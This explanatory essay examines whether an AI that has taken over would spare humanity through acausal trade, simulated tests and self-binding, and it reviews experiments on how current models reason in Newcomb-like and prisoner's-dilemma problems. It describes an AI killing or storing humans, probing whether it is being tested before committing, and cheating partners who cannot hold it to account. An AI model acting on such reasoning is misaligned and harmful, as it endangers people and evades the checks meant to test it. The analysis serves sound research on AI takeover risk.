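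Kind civilisations could also help doomed people without trading with the AI. Soares suggested in a comment on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that they could run "rescue simulations", which recreate those people and let them go on living somewhere safe. Working out whom to recreate may be no harder than working out what their AI wanted, and the AI would not have to agree to anything. Another commenter leaned towards a similar idea, an Earth-like reserve in a universe that humans control. If kind civilisations use their resources this way, copies of us might live on elsewhere, but the AI on Earth would gain nothing by sparing the originals.

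## Whether an AI would bind itself before it learns, 2024 to 2026

Many of the proposed bargains appeal to an AI only while it doesn't know whether its world is real, how hard alignment is, or who might reward it. Such a bargain could last longer if the AI bound itself early, by changing its own code so that neither it nor its successors would ever harm humans.

### Binding before looking

In Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, an AI earns the ten planets only if it binds itself before it is clever or well informed enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. It also must not settle a large part of space, which would force the simulators to simulate a much bigger world, or build successors that could detect the simulation.

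Without that rule, the AI would do better to find out whether it is in a test before it commits to sparing humans. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that it is in a test. Sparing humans gains it ten planets in a test and loses it one in the real world. If it binds itself straight away, it gains 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 planets on average. If it could find out first without giving anything up, it would spare humans only in the test and gain 5 on average. But simulators who follow Matolcsi's rule give no planets to an AI that investigates, so investigating first gains it nothing in either world.

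An AI may find it difficult to bind itself. Matolcsi admits that it would more or less have to solve the alignment problem to be sure its successors would keep the rule. He would let it take as long as it needed, and thinks it would want to solve that problem anyway before it built anything cleverer than itself. But it would have to do this without becoming much cleverer in the meantime. An AI that could take over the world but could not yet control its successors might have to either break the rules or stay as it was for years while galaxies moved out of its reach.

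Commenters disagreed about whether the AI needs to commit itself early. One argued that even if humans could never have solved alignment, the AI would need evidence to conclude this, such as how intelligent humans are, so it would have to commit itself before gathering any. Another replied that superintelligences trading with each other can take all the time they want. That is true if the partners exist and will still trade once the AI knows everything. It isn't true of a simulated test, which works only while the AI doubts whether it is in a simulation, because that doubt fades as the AI learns more.

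A young AI might also be unable to bind the superintelligence it will become. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares a young AI's promises to a four-year-old's, much as Dai did with Matolcsi's promise. A change to the AI's code is stronger than a promise, but only if the young AI understands its own mind well enough to make the change last. The supplement warns that the young AI might be wrong about how it will think once it matures.

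### What a causal reasoner would write into its successor

An AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) may also want to bind itself, but it would do so to a much smaller extent. It judges a rewrite of itself by the effects, like any other act. A rewrite can affect a partner's prediction only if the partner predicts afterwards, using evidence that the rewrite has changed.

Suppose such an AI takes over on 1 March 2040 and rewrites itself on 1 June. It considers three possible partners, one at a time. Each partner gives ten planets to an AI that it predicts will spare humans, and the AI gives up one planet by sparing them.

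| Partner | When and how it predicts | Gain from a rule to spare humans, by CDT |
|---|---|---|
| **An inspector with a copy of the AI's old code** | 1 February 2040, from that copy | −1 planet |
| **Aliens who will visit Earth** | 1 September 2090, by reading the new code | 10 − 1 = 9 planets |
| **A civilisation too far away to receive any signal** | 1 September 2090, from its theory of how AIs arise | −1 planet |

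The inspector made its prediction before the rewrite, so the rewrite cannot change it. The aliens will read whatever the AI writes in June, so the AI gains by writing a rule they will reward. The distant civilisation predicts after the rewrite, but nothing the AI does can causally affect it, so the rewrite cannot change that prediction either. The rewritten AI would therefore keep its bargain with the aliens and cheat the inspector and the distant civilisation, which will give it nothing if they predict well.

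Only the distant civilisation is a partner in acausal trade in the strict sense. Simulators are more like the aliens, because they check the AI's code after it has rewritten itself. Matolcsi's offer can therefore influence a CDT agent that thinks it may be in a test, but an insurance pool run by unreachable civilisations cannot.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes the same distinction. A CDT agent has a reason to make commitments that influence how others treat it, but it won't necessarily act as though it had made commitments that would have influenced nobody. One commenter, Chris Leong, thought that if CDT agents often turn themselves into agents that follow something like updateless decision theory (UDT), it would be fair to say that CDT loses the competition. DiGiovanni answered that CDT agents would have no reason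 to adopt all of the UDT-like behaviour.

Nesov argued that an AI probably wouldn't be clearly committed to CDT before it settled on a decision theory, so its first clear theory might already be a relative of UDT. In that case it would skip the stage in the table. Nobody knows which theory an AI would settle on, or whether it would do so before it had learned too much.

### Does success favour agents that pay?

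Supporters of UDT and similar theories often argue that agents who follow them end up richer. If so, the AIs that become powerful might tend to honour bargains with distant agents. DiGiovanni finds no clear pressure toward such AIs.

The argument was about counterfactual mugging, where Omega asks an agent for $100 after the agent has lost a coin toss. A commenter called interstice argued that a CDT agent would commit in advance to paying, either in this game or in all games like it, because otherwise it would end up with less on average than an agent that pays by nature. DiGiovanni replied that in the case at issue, the agent finds itself facing Omega with no earlier chance to commit. Selection favours agents whose character leads others to treat them well, but DiGiovanni saw no reason for it to favour agents that give up money as if their character had once influenced how they were treated,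 when it never had.

Which of them is right depends on the coin. Suppose a thousand payers each meet Omega once, and Omega tosses a separate coin for each. About 500 win $10,000 and 500 lose $100, for a total gain of about $4,950,000, while a thousand refusers gain nothing. Paying would do well here even for agents that never had a chance to commit. But if a single digit of pi decides the bet for everyone and comes out against them, the payers lose $100,000 in total and the refusers lose nothing.

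A bargain that depends on whether alignment is possible for anyone is like the second case. If alignment is impossible, no real agent ever benefited from keeping such a bargain. An AI might still have learned to keep its side in many earlier bets on different facts, and carry that habit over to this one.

DiGiovanni also discusses Soares's example of two agents, Alice and Bob, who will be offered one of two trades with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and the other is the reverse. They can't pay each other, but Soares expects smart agents to accept whichever trade comes up. DiGiovanni answers that CDT agents could commit to this policy beforehand, but if they haven't, Bob has a reason to accept a loss only if his decision is closely tied to Alice's. It might not be, because two agents can consult the same theory and still differ in how they model the problem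 or which evidence they notice.

Training may even favour the opposite habit. DiGiovanni cites an example from Garrabrant, in which a learner plays the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it. The learner starts by cooperating, but occasionally defects at random to see what happens. The opponent can't foresee a random move, so it cooperates and the learner scores higher. The learner then defects more often, the opponent comes to expect this and defects too, and the learner never connects the two changes. DiGiovanni also cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, under some assumptions, a common kind of reinforcement learning (training by reward) can settle only on taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

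These results concern simple learners, and an AI that has also read a great deal of human philosophy might reason differently. But DiGiovanni notes that updating on evidence works well in the vast majority of decisions. An AI that had always updated would have to break that habit at the critical moment and work out which policy would have looked best before it learned what it now knows.

### The costliest choices come first

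Greenblatt also noted that the AI has to give up the most during the takeover and just after it, when it may still be bad at predicting distant partners. If it can't tell whether anyone would reward it, it will treat humans the same way whether or not such partners exist. The partners can foresee this, so they have no reason to reward its early behaviour. The AI can foresee that too, so no trade takes place.

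He thought that a well-specified, binding commitment from humanity might avoid this problem, though people would also need aliens or other branches to make similar commitments. A young AI can read a promise on the internet without simulating anybody. But it would still have to predict whether the winners would keep that promise a very long time in the future.

Suppose the young AI thinks that sparing humans raises its chance of a reward by only one percentage point. At Matolcsi's upper figure, it loses one part in a hundred million of what it could reach by delaying a year, so a reward worth more than a millionth of that total would still justify the delay. But if a less violent takeover lowered its chance of winning by one percentage point, the reward would have to be worth about as much as everything it hoped to win. Weak prediction therefore makes the delay harder to justify, and a less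 violent takeover practically impossible to justify.

One reply is that the AI could put off the decision. A commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* suggested that it could leave humans alone until it was able to run powerful simulations of its own, then kill everyone if the trade turned out not to work. The AI would avoid giving up Earth's share of sunlight for good, but it would still have to keep people alive during its early growth, which is most of the total burden.

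If the AI waited, the people alive at the time would get a reprieve of unknown length. The AI would make the final decision when it knew far more, so a reason based on its early ignorance would no longer protect them.

Humans might not keep much of their world in the meantime. According to Redwood Research's notes on AI takeover, an AI with a very weak motive to spare people could boil the oceans and keep them in shelters. Someone in the discussion of the notes suggested that the AI could expand at full speed until it had enough industry to build the shelters, pause while it moved everyone in, and then carry on. Leaving the Earth intact would delay the AI longer, though probably by less than a year.

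The AI could also scan people's brains and keep only the copies. The notes count a scan as death if the person would object to it on reflection, and Greenblatt also counts it as death if nobody ever runs the copy. An AI that stored everyone this way while it decided what to do would have killed all the living people, and its later decision would determine whether any of them came back.

### How present models reason about similar agents

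Some researchers have asked existing AI models about such choices. In 2024 Oesterheld and others released a dataset of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some questions test whether a model can work out what a given theory recommends, and others ask what the model itself would do. More capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory (EDT). Anthropic found the same pattern when it evaluated its model Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, according to Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

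The dataset gives little evidence about whether a model prefers EDT or something like UDT, a distinction that matters once an AI learns what its partners do. Emery Cooper, who worked on the dataset, reviewed 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the EDT answer. On 13 of them, Cooper thinks that EDT, updateless EDT, and Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory all give the same answer. Only two distinguish ordinary EDT from the updateless theories. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's evaluation, suggests that models with a better understanding of decision theory do something "that EDT-vs-CDT cannot quite measure".

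Kundu and colleagues had nine models each play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma after being told how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Each model made ten choices at every level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, all the models except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected almost every time.

| Model | What it did as the stated similarity rose |
|---|---|
| **Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B** | Went from always defecting to always cooperating, with the change complete somewhere between 60% and 80% |
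| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its choices, then fell back to none |
| **GPT 5.4 mini** | Defected at every level |
| **GPT-4o** | Mixed the two at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

Their written reasoning suggests that the models that cooperated mostly did so for their own benefit. They rarely mentioned the players' total welfare. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence, even at 100% similarity, which is how a CDT agent reasons.

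A further test casts doubt on how carefully the cooperative models were thinking. Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which reveal nothing about how a player decides. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognised the score as noise, yet when it reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. The researchers warn that later models may examine the source of such a score more critically and behave differently as a result.

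These results are weak evidence of what an AI would do after taking over the world. The models had nothing at stake, and they didn't have to work out for themselves whether a similar agent existed. They never had to keep a bargain after learning that the other side would not reciprocate, or rewrite themselves so that they would keep it. They are also weaker than the best models available now, and far weaker than an AI that could seize power. At most, the results show that some current models can follow the argument for cooperating with a similar agent and sometimes act on it.

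### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

In Redwood Research's notes in September 2025, Greenblatt wrote that if misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of all people to die, and he put the chance of extinction at about 25%. He thinks there is an 85% chance that the AIs will have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that it exists and works. The motive might not be enough if an AI is impatient or racing against other AIs. An AI might also never act on it, since human organisations almost never pursue their tiniest priorities well.

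When a reader asked how much of this depended on trade, Greenblatt guessed 60%, with the other 40% coming from the AI's own kindness. He counts both ordinary sales to aliens and acausal bargains as trade. He also says outsiders might want the AI to hurt people, for example to carry out a threat, though he thinks this is unlikely. He expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of people even if the AI's later expansion doesn't cause extinction.

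Another reader accepted the same list of motives but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15%. They gave 1% to kindness left over from training, 1% to trade with humans in other branches, and 5 to 10% to aliens, whether or not the AI ever met them. The aliens would have to mind the loss of humanity in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for. These two people broadly agree about how trade would work, yet their estimates differ so much that neither set deserves much weight.

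*If Anyone Builds It* repeats Soares's earlier case against bargains with an AI that humans can't read, but accepts that two superintelligences could make such deals. In 2014, researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, described a program called FairBot, which reads another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if their code is different. But a distant partner can't read the AI's code, and would have to predict that code from general knowledge of how such AIs arise.

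In May 2026 Tom Davidson published a short post, *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade*. He argued that traders would want to simulate our world because it is about to develop the ability to lock in deals. Even if somebody else ran the simulation for entertainment, he added, it would reveal who ends up with power and what they value, and its owner could sell that information to the traders.

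Wei Dai thought the title was too confident. He argued that every decision theory we have has serious known flaws, so nobody can use one to be sure that acausal trade happens. Even if it does, the simulators might follow a theory that doesn't recommend it, or we might have nothing they want. Davidson wasn't very sure either, but he thought people could be confident about acausal trade without solving decision theory, just as they know murder is wrong without having solved ethics. He argued that simulations allow a form of trade even under CDT, that EDT and UDT both seem to support acausal trade, and that it would be enough for some powerful agents to follow one of these theories.

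Dai was not persuaded by the number of theories that agree, because people are bad at identifying the possible answers to a philosophical question. For example, in the first half-century of decision theory, nobody thought updatelessness might be worth investigating. Dai would not defer much to specialists either, because people are also bad at finding flaws in their favourite ideas.

Dai then said that trade could break down even among agents that want it, because there are too many civilisations to simulate them all. Traders would have to simulate a sample and decide what to give based on the results. A civilisation could then benefit from what others give without giving anything itself, and if enough did this, the trade might collapse. Davidson replied that if every civilisation simulates a million others, each should be simulated about a million times, so traders could reward only those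 they see rewarding others. He left open whether civilisations would reach that arrangement.

His reply deals with the worry that most civilisations would go unwatched. But two random civilisations would hardly ever simulate each other, so each would have to check how the other treats third parties, including in simulations the other runs. An AI on Earth faces the same temptation to free-ride. If distant traders reward all AIs of its type according to how the sampled ones behave, its own treatment of humans has no effect on what it receives unless it is in the sample. An EDT agent might still spare humans, because its choice is evidence about what the sampled AIs do, but a CDT agent sure it was not in the sample would have no reason to.
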